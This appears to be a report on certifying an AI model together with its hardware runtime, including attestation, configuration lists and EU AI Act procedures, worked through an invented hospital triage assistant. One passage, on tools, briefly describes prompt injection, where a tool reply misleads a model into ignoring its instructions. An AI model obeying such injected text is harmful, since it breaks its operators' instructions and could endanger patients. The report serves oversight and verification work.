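# Certifying an AI model together with the hardware it runs on

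## Certificates, attestations and the equipment that runs an AI model

A joint certificate for an AI model and its hardware would be a formal statement by a responsible body that a particular model, running on particular chips and software, meets stated requirements. Machines could then prove that they run the certified combination, and the issuing body could withdraw the certificate if a fault were found. Much of the groundwork already exists. Certification bodies approve smart cards, aircraft and gambling machines, and processors on sale today can produce signed reports about the software they have loaded. But as of December 2026, no scheme combines these pieces into a complete process for AI models, from testing to withdrawal.

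Certifying a model together with its hardware depends on distinguishing certificates from attestations. A certificate records an independent assessor's conclusion that a product met a written list of requirements, based on the assessor's own tests or an examination of another laboratory's tests. An attestation records which processor and firmware a machine has and which software it has loaded, without judging their quality. A server running a dangerous model can therefore produce a valid attestation, and a hospital can hold a certificate for an excellent model while its server runs something else.

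### One word in two professions

Certifiers and computer engineers mean different things by "attestation". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines attestation as issuing a statement that something has met its requirements. Certification is attestation by a third party, independent of both supplier and user, while a supplier's attestation about its own product is a "declaration".

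*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps behind a statement that a product meets its requirements. Someone sets the requirements; testers, inspectors or auditors gather evidence; a reviewer decides whether the evidence is sufficient; the responsible body issues the statement; and further checks, known as surveillance, keep it valid. According to the primer, a supplier's own declaration is generally enough where failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. A tool that ranks emergency patients fits the first condition poorly, because its errors could do serious harm.

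RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" in a third sense, for technical assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. From here on, this report uses the word only as engineers do, to mean signed evidence from a machine about the hardware and software it is running.

### What happens between question and answer

The example used throughout is an invented hospital that runs a triage assistant. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and the model suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. The model has 70 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training produced. At 8 bits each, they fill about 70 gigabytes. The model is open-weight, so anyone may download the weights. It runs on one server with eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic.

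When the nurse presses enter, the text goes to the server's CPU, a general-purpose processor made by Intel or AMD. The CPU runs the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and computes the answers. The hospital probably took the engine from an open-source project such as vLLM or SGLang. At start-up, the engine read the weights from disk and spread them over the GPUs, roughly 9 gigabytes to each. Now it splits the nurse's text into tokens (words and fragments of words), turns them into numbers and passes the work to the GPU driver. The driver, which comes from the GPU's maker, translates the work into commands for the chip. The chip must already be running firmware from the same maker, the low-level software that starts it and controls its basic functions. The GPUs multiply the input by the weights, layer after layer, exchanging partial results, and return a score for every possible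 next token. The engine picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred rounds.

The developer of the model supplied the weights, though a different company or a volunteer may have compressed them to 8 bits. Volunteers and firms working on an open-source project supplied the engine. In this example, NVIDIA supplied the driver, the GPU firmware and the GPUs, and Intel or AMD supplied the CPU. The server's builder added firmware, and the hospital's technicians chose the operating system and the settings. Everything beneath the weights, from the engine down to the chips, makes up the hardware runtime, and no single supplier is responsible for the whole system.

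The runtime can change the answers, even when the model is nominally the same. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues gave a multiple-choice knowledge exam to one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in several set-ups. It scored 51.4% on a protected CPU with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and 58.9% on a GPU at 16 bits. They attributed the gap to precision and to the amount of text the model could take in at once. With 500 questions per run, the gap is probably more than noise, although their three CPU runs differed by up to four points. Carnahan and Phelps give an example that applies here. A standard meant to make coffee pots electrically safe is inadequate if it covers only the cord and not the heating element.

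### Digests, signatures and isolated memory

A certificate and a machine can be connected only if both refer to exactly the same files. Each file can be identified by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one bit of one weight produces an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A digest does not show whether the file is any good. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security specifications, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software digest only becomes meaningful once it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

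A digital signature shows who issued a piece of data and that nobody has changed it since. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. To show whose key it is, the usual solution is a digital certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. (This is another sense of "certificate", which concerns who owns a key and not quality.) The maker's key signs the certificate for each chip, a higher key signs the certificate for the maker's key, and so on up to a root key that the checking party already holds. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software.

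To produce an attestation, the machine computes digests, called measurements, of the software it loads. It signs them with the chip's key, together with a nonce, a random number that the checking party has just sent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that binding the measurements to the nonce prevents an operator from replaying an old clean report.

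The measurements do not automatically cover the model. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that attesting a model version requires measuring the model file as well as the machine's startup, and that not all deployments do so. Without that extra measurement, the hospital can prove that a genuine, correctly started server is in the rack, but not that the approved triage model is on it.

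A report about loaded software would also be worth little if the machine's administrator could change the program afterwards. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects fingerprints and keys on phones. On servers, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host system never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software at launch. Intel and AMD build this into CPUs. NVIDIA's version extends the protected area to the GPUs and encrypts the links between the chips. On its HGX B200 and B300 systems, the protected area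 spans up to eight GPUs, which would cover the hospital's server.

Sources disagree on how well this protects against someone with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues wrote that memory encryption prevents even physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, states that such an environment is not by design secure against a physical attacker, so anyone relying on it must separately assess where the machine is and who can reach it. The survey's caution is the better guide, since researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips. The risk is serious for a government whose rival owns the building but minor for a hospital that wants to catch its own mistakes.

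### Who checks whom

Someone has to read the signed report and act on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gave the parties involved their usual names. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet technical standards, issued the document as RFC 9334. Its official status is informational, although people often call it a standard. It defines a vocabulary and an architecture and leaves the data formats to others.

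| Role | What it does | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own hardware and software | The triage server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | NVIDIA and the CPU's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | Chip makers for firmware; a certification body for the model and engine |
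| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values under a set policy and issues a result | A checking service that the hospital or a regulator runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The patient-record system, which withholds records from a server that fails |

The last entry resembles an example in the document, in which a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state.

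A machine builds up its evidence in stages as it starts. Code in the chip's read-only memory measures the next program, the bootloader, before starting it. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel, and the chain can continue to the application. In a machine with several processors, each one signs evidence about itself, and a lead attester collects and forwards it. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. If a model's approval is withdrawn, a server using the passport model may keep presenting its old result, whereas a background check at each new connection would pick up the change.

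The third row of the table shows where a certificate could be linked to an attestation. Reference values typically come from manufacturers. NVIDIA can supply the digest of its own firmware, but it does not assess which language model is fit to rank patients. If a certification body tested the triage assistant and published the digests of the exact files it approved, the verifier's comparison would show whether this server runs those files.

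### Why anyone wants the two joined

Without evidence from the hardware, a hospital depends on records that the system makes about itself, so, as Sokolov puts it, "the witness is also the suspect." If someone swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the log can still be well formed and correctly signed. Schnabl and colleagues point out that attested audits would also catch honest mistakes, such as a technician installing the wrong version or mixing up two sets of test results.

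In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, withdrawal means that the issuing body revokes its own statement, which changes nothing on any server. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes issuing certificates as signed digital files, each referring to the digest of the audit behind it, and publishing suspensions and revocations so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status. This would spread the news quickly, but a relying party would still have to refuse service to stop the model. The Trusted Computing Group states that a verifier has no effect on security if it merely logs its results where nobody looks.

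Governments have a similar interest at a larger scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how one state could check that another evaluates the risks of powerful models before deploying them widely. They divide the problem into checking that declared computing is what its owner claims, and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Certified configurations and attestation would help with the first check but would miss a data centre that reports nothing. The paper is also concerned with thousands of chips working for months, which is far more computing than one hospital server does. Baker and colleagues expect verification through chips and attached devices to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They judge that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation.

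### From an open question to working parts

Some of the techniques involved are older than the idea of combining them. Birkholz and colleagues include the case of a manufacturer that releases a model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed attestation. Schnabl and colleagues trace the binding of neural networks to trusted hardware back to DeepAttest, a 2019 system that offered no link to an audit. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues make the connection with public oversight in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025). Question 73 in that paper is how to make code and weights run only under a licence that the chip verifies, "so that distributed AI executables can only be run on approved chips". Question 63 is how to check that the version in use is the one that was audited.

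Reuel and colleagues sketched a procedure for checking that the system a user reaches is the one an auditor examined. The developer loads the model and its surrounding software into a cluster of protected machines. When the auditor has finished, the machines produce a certificate of what they ran, which goes into a public registry. Users can later request a certificate with every answer, and it would no longer match the registered one if the system had changed. The paper identified several obstacles. Models may change more often than auditors can examine them, and all testing and use would have to take place on protected machines, at considerable cost. Users would also need a signal as simple as a browser's warning about an unsafe website. At the time, NVIDIA's H100 was the most notable GPU with a trusted execution environment, and protection mostly did not extend across several chips.

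The limit on using several chips together no longer applies, at least within one server. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, also reports that protected inference now reaches 98% of normal performance in the best case.

Schnabl and colleagues built much of the audit procedure in 2025. In their prototype, the auditor's test code and the developer's model enter the protected environment encrypted, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The environment runs the test and signs a statement binding the digests of the model, test code and data to the score. The statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends a question, a protected environment loads the model, stops if its digest differs from the one in the log, and otherwise returns the answer with signed evidence linking it to the audited model and its score. The prototype worked but was slow, because it used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which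 run on CPUs. A small compressed model produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. At their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, the protected run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The factor of 21.7 in their introduction matches the CPU run without protection. They expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

Industry has partly answered Question 73, for commercial reasons. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that owners of valuable models fear that whoever runs the hardware will copy the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports on a scheme from the company OPAQUE that keeps the weights encrypted until a machine proves that it meets conditions signed by the model's builder. A key broker sends the machine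 a single-use challenge, checks the attestation that comes back, and releases the decryption key only if everything matches. The builder can also cut off access later. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The 91 tests in its public suite use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks, so they test the software's logic but not the hardware.

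Here the broker controls access by withholding the decryption key, whereas Reuel and colleagues had in mind a licence check on the chip, which remains a research problem. The broker would achieve nothing for the hypothetical hospital, because its model is open-weight. Anyone can download the unencrypted file, so there is no key to withhold. Control over such a model has to come from the chips or from relying parties that refuse to deal with an uncertified machine.

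*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a signed record for each answer that an auditor or a court could check afterwards. The record would contain digests of the question, the response and the weights, along with the device's identifier, the compression level and the engine's version. In September 2026, Ansari's *Beyond Training* surveyed what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered to customers and found that none provided such a record or exposed attested inference through its API. Ansari rated attested inference as two to three years from routine use, held back more by product decisions than by missing technology, and certificates for each output as five to ten years away. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement; a second rater checked seven of the survey's twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Three of the four companies had offered tools for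 evaluating models, but none of the three signed the results.

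## Deciding exactly what the certificate covers

A signed report from a server is useful only if someone has already written down the certified configuration, which is the exact list of model files, settings, software versions and chips that the certificate covers. Engineers rarely write such a list in full. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey of 9,018 machine-learning papers that used locally run language models. Of the papers that released no code, only about 36% mentioned the inference engine.

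### The hospital's list, line by line

The invented hospital's list might look like the one below. Its entries are also invented, but each stands for something that can change what the nurse sees.

| Line | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Digest of every file; no add-on weights | Someone loads a different model under the same name |
| Tokenizer and configuration files | Digest of each file | The right weights receive the wrong numbers |
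| Precision | 8 bits per weight | A technician saves memory with a 4-bit copy |
| Generation settings | At most 1,024 new tokens; reasoning mode off | Answers stop before they reach the urgency level |
| System prompt, filters and answer reader | Digest of each file | Someone deletes the instruction to flag chest pain |
| Inference engine | One release, by digest, with its start-up options | An upgrade brings new default settings |
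| Driver and firmware | Named releases for GPUs, CPU and server | The server runs an unsafe or untested release |
| GPUs | Eight NVIDIA B200s in protected mode | The model moves to chips that nobody tested |
| Intended use | Adult emergency patients; a nurse reads every suggestion | A children's ward starts using it |

Machines can produce evidence for most of these lines. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US non-profit MITRE and two companies, proposes a single signature over a manifest that lists the weights, tokenizer and configuration. The check then fails if anyone pairs the approved weights with a different tokenizer. The draft treats weights differently from ordinary software because weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and the group considers a full digest at start-up too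 slow. The machine instead decrypts the weights with a method that fails if anyone has altered the file, and it records a digest of the encrypted version.

Many hospitals may share one certificate, but two hospitals that encrypt identical weights with different keys get different digests. The certificate therefore has to list the digests of the unencrypted files, and somebody has to confirm that each encrypted copy was made from those files.

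The cap on answer length is easy to leave out of the certificate. Verma ran one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 1,319 school-level maths problems several times, changing only the cap. The model scored 0.08% at 8 tokens, because the engine cut off every answer, 51.55% at 256 tokens and 93.18% at 1,024. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode on, it scored 8.4% with a cap of 256 tokens, because the reasoning used up the tokens needed for the answer. If the cap were too low, a triage model that explains itself before giving the urgency level would fail in the same way, even though every digest of the weights would still be correct.

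The program that reads the urgency level out of the model's text belongs on the list for a similar reason. Verma scored one frozen set of answers with three such programs and got results ranging from 54.59% to 90.37%.

Spina and colleagues recommend keeping system prompts and filter rules in separate files so that the machine can measure each one individually. If the prompt is in the application's code, only the digest of the whole application covers it, and a change in that digest doesn't show whether someone corrected a typo or rewrote the program. They also warn that much AI software is written in languages such as Python, which can load or generate code while running. Measurements of files at start-up may miss that code.

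Spina and colleagues check that drivers and firmware meet a minimum version, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old release with a known vulnerability. A certificate about the model's answers needs a stricter rule, because a minimum version also admits later releases that nobody has tested with the model. The certification body can combine the two rules by listing the releases it has tested and removing any that later prove unsafe.

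Each of the eight GPUs has to produce its own report, and under the MITRE draft the whole server fails if any one of them fails. The number of GPUs matters as well as the type, because an engine divides the arithmetic differently over four GPUs than over eight, which can change the rounding.

Intended use has no digest, so a server in a children's ward can produce valid evidence for a model that the certification body tested only on adults. The hospital has to enforce the limit to adult patients through its own rules, and an inspector can check compliance only by visiting or reading records.

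### One configuration, a family or an envelope

A certificate for one exact configuration is the simplest to test and check. The verifier has one set of reference values, and the certificate does not apply if anything differs from them. But when NVIDIA releases a driver that closes a security hole, the hospital has to choose between a certified server with a known weakness and a repaired server without a certificate.

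The certification body can instead approve a family of configurations and list every member. Suppose the supplier of the triage assistant wants to sell to hospitals that use 3 GPU models, 2 precisions, 3 engines and 4 driver releases. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 configurations. Each engine needs its own test, because in the survey that Verma cites, five engines running the same model got scores on a maths test that differed by up to 16.6 percentage points.

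Running Verma's 1,319 maths problems on all 72 configurations would produce 94,968 answers, but checking them takes little work because a program scores them. Human review takes more work. Doctors would need 1,200 hours to review 500 triage answers for each configuration at two minutes per answer. A fifth driver release would add 18 configurations and another 300 hours of review.

Testing twelve well-chosen configurations instead of all of them would cost less and still include every possible pairing of two choices, such as a particular driver with a particular engine. At least twelve are needed because 3 GPU models and 4 drivers make 12 pairings. A fault that appears whenever a particular driver runs with a particular engine would show up in this sample, but one that also requires a particular GPU model might not.

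A performance envelope replaces the list with limits on results, such as a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of patient cases and a maximum number of missed emergencies. The certificate covers any runtime that stays within those limits, so the supplier could move to a new engine as soon as it passed the test. But attestation doesn't measure accuracy, so the verifier would need a signed test result from someone it trusts. The supplier would also have a reason to tune the runtime to the known cases, or to run the test several times and submit the best score.

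For the hospital, the most practical choice is probably to combine the envelope and the list. The certification body tests each new runtime against the envelope's limits and adds its digests to the list if it passes. Verifiers can then keep comparing digests, and the supplier does not have to start again for each engine.

### What the evaluator leaves outside

Every certificate leaves something out, so it depends on what its issuer assumes about the rest. Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, uses the term "target of evaluation" for the software, firmware or hardware under examination, possibly with its guidance documents (*CC:2022*, 2022). Everything else is the operational environment. The supplier writes a security target, which sets out the product's security requirements based on the threats, the organisation's policies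 and the assumptions about the environment. The fifth edition of the framework's first part, published in May 2026, keeps the target of evaluation as its core concept (ISO, 2026).

The assumptions can determine whether a flaw counts against the product. Under Common Criteria, a weakness is "exploitable" if an attacker can use it in the operational environment, and "residual" if only an attacker with greater means than the evaluators anticipated could. A weakness that allows a physical attack on a GPU's protected memory could therefore be residual in the hospital's locked server room but exploitable if the same machine were in a building that a hostile party controls.

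The environment also includes people. According to a note in Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025), evaluations typically assume that administrators always follow the policies in the security target, though the level of trust varies. For the triage assistant, the hospital would have to accept the assumptions that technicians install only listed software, nurses enter symptoms accurately, and a doctor remains responsible for the decision.

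The target of a joint certificate must include the GPUs, driver and engine. If the evaluators placed them in the environment, they would be assuming that the hardware runtime works correctly, which the certificate is partly meant to establish. A supplier that wants an easy evaluation could also leave smaller parts, such as the filters, outside the target and still advertise a certified assistant.

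Common Criteria offers a partial remedy, the protection profile, which states the security needs for a type of product, whoever makes it. Under strict conformance, a supplier's security target must contain every requirement in the profile and may add more. A group of hospitals could write a profile for triage assistants that requires the filters and the answer reader to be inside the target of evaluation. Each supplier's product would still need its own evaluation, whereas a performance envelope admits any runtime with good enough results.

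### What may change without a new certificate

A certificate that froze all the software on the hospital's server would be a nuisance, because some of it has nothing to do with ranking patients. European regulators of measuring instruments have dealt with the same problem in scales, fuel pumps and electricity meters. In its advisory Guide 7.2, WELMEC (2023), a cooperation between the legal metrology authorities of the EU and EFTA countries, describes how a manufacturer can separate the "legally relevant" software, which affects the official measurement, from everything else. If the separation meets the guide's conditions, the manufacturer can change the other software without a new conformity assessment.

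The conditions are strict:

- The manufacturer names every module that belongs to the legally relevant part.
- The two parts communicate only through one small interface, which the relevant part controls. The interface itself counts as legally relevant.
- The relevant software produces the official reading, shows it so that nobody can confuse it with other information, and gives other programs the measurement data only afterwards.

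The WELMEC (2025) edition of Guide 7.2 had a separate chapter on software separation. WELMEC (2026) dropped that chapter and instead lists interference by other software among the attacks that a manufacturer must guard against. Separation remains voluntary. A manufacturer can use a ready-made solution from Guide 7.3 or justify its own design with a risk assessment. One solution in Guide 7.3 is to enclose the other software in a library that only the relevant software can call (WELMEC, 2026). WELMEC suggests that anyone who has difficulty with the new approach use the 2025 edition for 18 months.

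WELMEC Guide 7.1 (2026) recommends that examiners decide which parts are relevant by imagining the "measurement chain", the path from the physical quantity to the displayed result. Anything that contributes to that path is relevant. In a voltmeter, this includes the voltage reading but not a clock that the maker added for the user's convenience.

In the hospital, the path runs from the nurse's text to the urgency level on the screen, and includes the tokenizer, system prompt, weights, engine, driver, GPUs, filters and answer reader. A page that reports average waiting times is off the path, provided that it reads the urgency level only after the nurse has seen it. Separation keeps the number of configurations at 72. If the certificate also covered three versions of the waiting-time page, there would be 216. Separation does not reduce the number below 72, because GPU, precision, engine and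 driver are all on the path.

One weak point in the comparison is how language models share hardware. Engines usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and Verma lists the make-up of the batch and the reuse of cached work among the factors that determine how an engine computes its text. A letter-writing tool that sends requests to the same engine could therefore change a triage answer without changing any certified file. Under the 2023 guide, other software on a measuring instrument must not influence the scheduling or running time of the measurement. The simplest equivalent for the hospital is to give the triage assistant its own engine.

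Metrology also combines an envelope with a list. An instrument's errors must stay below a legal maximum, and its certificate must identify every approved software version. Guide 7.1 also requires the certificate to explain how to display the current version on an instrument in use. Guide 7.2 treats giving two different versions the same identifier as an attack. A label such as "70B, 8-bit" would have the same flaw, because two volunteers who compress the same model can produce different files that fit the label, but digests would distinguish the files.

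### Documents, tools, fine-tuned copies and several servers

Many hospitals would want the assistant to look up their own treatment guidelines and add the relevant passages to the nurse's question. Those passages can affect the answer as much as the system prompt does. The certification body could list a digest of the whole collection, but then the certificate would stop covering the server whenever a guideline changed. It could instead list only the approved sources and accept that their contents will change. Spina and colleagues allow for both in a signed manifest of document digests and database addresses, and they propose monitoring that flags connections to anything else. In their scheme, customers can add sources within limits that the platform's supplier sets.

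If the contents are free to change, the certificate covers how the assistant finds and uses documents, but not the answers it bases on a new document. WELMEC addresses a similar problem by requiring a notice on any measurement result that depends on a dynamic module, such as one that learns during use. The triage screen could likewise show which guidelines the assistant consulted and their dates.

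Tools are harder to cover. If the assistant can order a blood test or reserve a bed, it depends on other systems that may change at any time, and the hospital has no file of those systems from which to compute a digest. Common Criteria calls such a system an external entity, meaning that it interacts with the target from outside the boundary. The certificate can still cover which tools the model may call and with what permissions. Guide 7.3 describes a "command interpreter" that could enforce these limits by receiving every command, passing on the permitted ones and rejecting the rest. The certification body could test the interpreter thoroughly, since it is ordinary software with a short list of allowed actions.

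The gate controls the model's requests to tools, but not the tools' replies. A reply may contain text that misleads the model into ignoring its instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Spina and colleagues say that attestation cannot address this attack. They also acknowledge that their monitoring cannot detect data hidden inside a permitted connection. Tools that only read information would be much easier to justify in a first certificate than tools that take actions.

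Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for instance on the hospital's own cases. If it rewrites the weights, the digests change and the certificate no longer covers the copy. But engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small extra file, called an adapter, which the engine applies as it runs. The original files still match their digests, although the model behaves differently. The MITRE draft's check for undeclared files would not necessarily catch this, because it covers executable code, and weights count as data. This is why the hospital's list rules out add-on weights and includes the engine's start-up options, which show whether the engine loads any. A supplier that wants to offer an adapted model can ask to add the adapter's digest to the list, but this means testing another member of the family.

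A hospital group might run the assistant on several servers. If each one holds a complete copy of the model, the certificate applies separately to each server that matches the list, and the system that distributes questions must send them only to those servers. A larger model may need to be split over several servers, for example four with eight GPUs each. The answer then also depends on the network equipment and communication software that carry partial results between the servers. WELMEC requires measurement data to be protected at every stage, including while it moves between components, and by the same reasoning these partial results should be protected too.

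The list would then have to give the number of servers, how the engine divides the model, and the network that connects them. Spina and colleagues' method produces one verdict for each machine, so the certification body would also need a rule for combining four verdicts and the 32 GPU reports behind them. If one server breaks down and the engine spreads the weights over the remaining three, every chip and file may still be genuine, but the hospital is running a configuration nobody certified.

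## Choosing who certifies and under which law

The hospital's list of files, versions and chips has no authority until someone signs it. The signer could be the triage assistant's supplier, a private certification body, a public authority or the chip maker. Each knows different things about the system and has different reasons to be lenient.

### Who could sign

The supplier knows the product best. It can retest within days when a new driver appears, and it doesn't have to show its system prompt or test cases to anyone. But it earns money only if the product passes.

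A private certification body sees many suppliers' products, so it can tell an ordinary error rate from a bad one. But the supplier chooses and pays the body, so one known for strictness can lose clients to a more lenient one.

A public authority doesn't depend on the supplier for business, and it may have the legal power to take a product off the market. But it often struggles to hire specialists in the newest technology, and it answers to a government that may want the product sold.

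NVIDIA knows more about its GPU firmware than any outsider but has no expertise in emergency medicine. If only NVIDIA could issue certificates, it could decide whose models run on the most widely used AI chips, and it would profit whenever a certificate required newer chips.

The most sensible arrangement for the hospital is probably for one independent body to sign the whole certificate, drawing on evidence from the others. An outside laboratory could evaluate the GPU once, and the certifier could reuse the result, as smart-card certifiers do with chips. The signature's legal force, if any, depends on the country and on how the supplier describes its product.

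### Two routes through the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. Article 6(1) and Annex I cover AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU product law, such as many medical devices. Article 6(2) and Annex III cover a list of sensitive uses, including biometrics, hiring and the triage of emergency patients.

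For every use in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body or certificate. The supplier checks its own quality management system, examines its technical file against the Act's requirements, confirms that its development process matches the file, and then signs an EU declaration of conformity.

The supplier of AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in the law covering that product. For example, EU medical device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs assessment by a notified body, a certification body that a member state has designated for the task.

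The triage assistant could fall into both groups. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified that the product law's procedure applies in that case. So if the assistant is a medical device, a notified body must examine it. If its supplier can maintain that it only helps to organise the queue, the supplier does the assessment itself. The model, GPUs and patients may be the same in both cases, but the intended purpose written by the supplier differs.

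Under a separate route for biometric systems, suppliers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (the official technical specifications that give a presumption of compliance) or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a notified body. The standards are late, which was one of the reasons for the 2026 amendments.

The same amendments made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for outside assessments of high-risk systems where one company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The office also handles outside assessments of high-risk systems that belong to very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the supplier pays. This power excludes AI in Annex I products, and biometrics is the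 only Annex III use that can require an outside assessment, so the power probably covers little beyond biometrics, and it does not cover the triage assistant.

### What an outside assessor may examine

A notified body that assesses a medical device under the AI Act gets full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the supplier's tests don't satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. That restriction protects trade secrets and would matter little for an open-weight model. The body also carries out periodic audits and may test the system again during them.

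Its competence in hardware is less certain. Under the amended Act, each body is designated for particular types of AI, identified by codes. For the triage assistant, a body would need the code for AI in medical devices and probably the one for generative AI. None of the codes concerns GPUs, drivers or inference engines. A body could subcontract that work to a hardware laboratory, but the hospital could not infer from the body's designation that anyone on its staff understands GPU firmware.

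Annex IV requires the supplier's technical file to include "the description of the hardware on which the AI system is intended to run", the versions of relevant software and firmware, and any requirements for updating them. The file must also list the computing resources used in testing, so an examiner can notice if the supplier tested on one kind of machine and recommends another. But the hardware description can be much less specific than the hospital's list. "A server with eight data-centre GPUs" might satisfy Annex IV, which doesn't require digests or separate results for each kind of hardware.

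The declaration of conformity is a better place to link the paperwork to the machine. Article 47 requires it to be machine-readable, and Annex V requires it to contain the system's name and type and "any additional unambiguous reference" that makes the system identifiable and traceable. A supplier could put the digest of the certified configuration there without any change in the law. A verifier could then look up the declaration for the software a server is running, though the declaration would still be the supplier's own statement.

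### Which dates hold

The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but left the rules on certificates alone.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation of notified bodies | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Certificates, declarations and CE marking | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk requirements for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
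| High-risk requirements for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

As of December 2026, the EU has rules for certificates, but no supplier needs one yet. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may assess the AI in them for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amended Article 113 doesn't specify which compliance date applies to a system that is both a medical device and an Annex III use, so a cautious supplier of triage software would work to the earlier one.

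According to the recitals (the explanatory part) of the European Union's amending regulation, a supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. A triage assistant that reached its first hospital before the deadline could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, though a significant change to its design would end the exemption. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

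By 2 August 2027 the Commission also has to specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited for products already covered by another law that gives equal protection.

### How long a certificate lasts

Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most five years for Annex I products and four years for Annex III systems, and a new assessment can extend it. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body may suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the supplier corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give its reasons, and the supplier can appeal. The body must also tell the other notified bodies about refusals and withdrawals, which makes it harder for a rejected supplier to get a certificate from one of them.

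A notified body may close before its certificates expire. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, those certificates can remain valid for nine months if another body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems. The new body must complete a full assessment within that time before it issues its own certificates.

A self-assessed triage assistant has no certificate to suspend. If it turned out to miss heart attacks, a market surveillance authority, the national agency that polices products on sale, would have to act against the product itself. Neither suspending a certificate nor acting against the product stops a server that is already running.

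### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system is on the market that the supplier did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and cybersecurity, or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

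Suppose the hospital replaces its eight B200s with a newer GPU. If the supplier's initial assessment covered both chips, the swap is not a substantial modification. If it didn't, the answer depends on whether the swap affects compliance, which somebody has to test. Moving the assistant to the children's ward is easier to judge, because it changes the intended purpose. Article 25 would then probably make the hospital the system's new "provider", the Act's word for whoever is responsible for it. The original supplier would have to give the hospital documentation and access for testing, and tell it about known failure modes.

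That duty to cooperate does not cover the volunteers who develop the inference engine. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help they will provide, but the rule exempts people who publish open-source tools and components. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even open ones.

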